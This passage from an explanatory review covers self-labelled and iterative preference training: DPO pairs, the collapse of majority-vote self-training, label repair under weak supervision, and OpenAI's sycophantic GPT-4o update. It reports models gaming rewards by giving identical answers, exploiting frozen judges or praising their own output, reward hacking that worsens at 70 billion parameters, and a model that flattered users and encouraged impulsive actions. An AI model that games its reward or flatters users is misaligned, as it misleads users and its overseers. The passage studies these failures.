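| Rejected responses from the original model as well | 4 | 25.7% |
| Both changes | 2 | 27.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the original model's bad responses. Llama 3.1 70B gained less, about three points. Taking the worse response from a different model also brings back the risk Curci and colleagues identified, that DPO learns the two models' differences in style.

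Both ordinary self-labelling and the new method also improved considerably when a separate judge with 13 billion parameters scored the responses, but a 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference. The pairs and the labeller therefore both contributed to the loop's slowdown.

Theory gives some support to running several self-labelled rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single round can fail with a probability of at least about √(κ/n), where n is the number of samples and κ is large for a poor starting model. Further rounds reduce κ exponentially, so the quality of the starting model matters less with each round. In the early rounds, however, the model rewards its own most confident outputs. The proof describes how this makes the model stable, but stability is useful only if those outputs are right.

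### Collapse, and a small dose of true answers

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, judged solutions only by the model's confidence in their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and every solution with the most common final answer earned a reward of 1. They used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs, but the labels also came from the model's own samples.

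Training on two of the three problem sets did about as well at its peak as training with the true answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns full reward because identical answers always agree with the majority. Longer training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but developers need some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

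A small number of true answers during training can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model answered questions about whether its own solutions were correct, and its answers set the reward. Late in training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Including true answers for 10 per cent of the prompts, or even 1 per cent, prevented the collapse.

*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes questions and another answers them. The system exploited its judge when the judge stayed frozen. Training the judge on data from the loop reduced the problem, and adding a small amount of real data near the end improved results further. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a cruder exploit, in which the policy can raise its score by adding praise for its own output. The developers based part of the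 reward on a rule-based checker, which gives no credit for praise.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that self-training can get worse through the dynamics of optimisation alone, even when the reward model makes no errors. The late collapse that Asghari and colleagues fixed with a small change to their update may be an example.

Larger models may not be safer in this respect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gave models deliberate faults and then trained them on labels derived from the consistency of their own answers. This training reduced reward hacking (pursuing a high score without doing the task properly) in 58 per cent of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. It did so in none of the runs with 70-billion-parameter models, where reward hacking became worse on average. Some other faults did improve with scale.

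### Labellers who often make mistakes

New labels from people correct a reward model's mistakes only if people can tell which response is better. People may often misjudge long proofs or large programs. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated this problem on tasks with known answers by having small models supervise larger ones. For example, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems for a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate, then judged pairs of the larger model's responses.

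Through imitation, the larger model became more accurate than its supervisor, though less accurate than it would have been with correct examples. Repeated rounds of DPO then improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. DPO did improve the model when a judge that was always right replaced the small one, so the poor labels were a large part of the problem.

Only a narrow range of values for the KL weight β gave any improvement, so tuning it was not a simple fix. The policy learned the judge's mistakes when β was too small, but a large β kept it too close to the starting model to unlearn the bad habits it had picked up from the examples.

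Their alternative uses the same kind of comparison to repair the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it can't repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the labeller to compare each new response with the existing example.
4. Replace up to 15 per cent of the examples, starting with the cases where the labeller is most confident.
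5. Repeat the process, and fine-tune the original pretrained model on the repaired examples.

This method beat DPO in all four simulated settings. The settings covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Replacing examples without asking the labeller made performance worse, so even the labeller's unreliable comparisons were useful.

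A simple calculation suggests why this method tolerates mistakes. Suppose that for each of 100 prompts, either the existing example or the new response is correct, but not both, and that 50 of the existing examples are correct. A labeller who is right 60 per cent of the time raises the number of correct examples from 50 to 60. Each wrong choice affects only one example, but DPO strengthens whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If the labeller is consistently fooled by confident explanations, DPO can make the policy more confident than any response in the data.

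Ye and colleagues also ran two rounds with people. Crowdworkers had one to two minutes to write each example and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two responses. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a forest that is missing from maps. In the comparison stage, a worker replaced this answer with the model's explanation of the machine learning method. As before, repairing the examples improved the 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did.

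The human test is less decisive than the simulations. The comparisons seem to have been fairly accurate despite the time limit, so the main weakness was in the examples. The researchers also collected the DPO comparisons for only one value of β and reused them for the others, so later rounds at those other values used responses from a different policy. They did not test a separate reward model with PPO. Their result is a reason to doubt repeated DPO when labels are poor, but it may not apply to every form of preference tuning.

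The repair method still samples responses from recent models and asks a labeller to compare them, but the model starts afresh each round while improvements accumulate in the dataset. This is similar to the most reliable setting that Wolf and colleagues found.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

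OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, along with other changes such as better use of the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable responses.

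The checks before release missed some of the same problems. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI measured the trial's success partly by the same kind of rating that the update rewarded. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good.

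The case involved reinforcement learning in a single update, and the company published no experiment separating the effects of the changes, so it is weak evidence about how much harm the ratings did. It does illustrate a limit of fresh human labels. New labels can correct a reward model's errors about what people prefer, but the ratings here were already recent and came from real users. If users prefer flattery when they rate a response, collecting their ratings more often trains the model to flatter them sooner. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.
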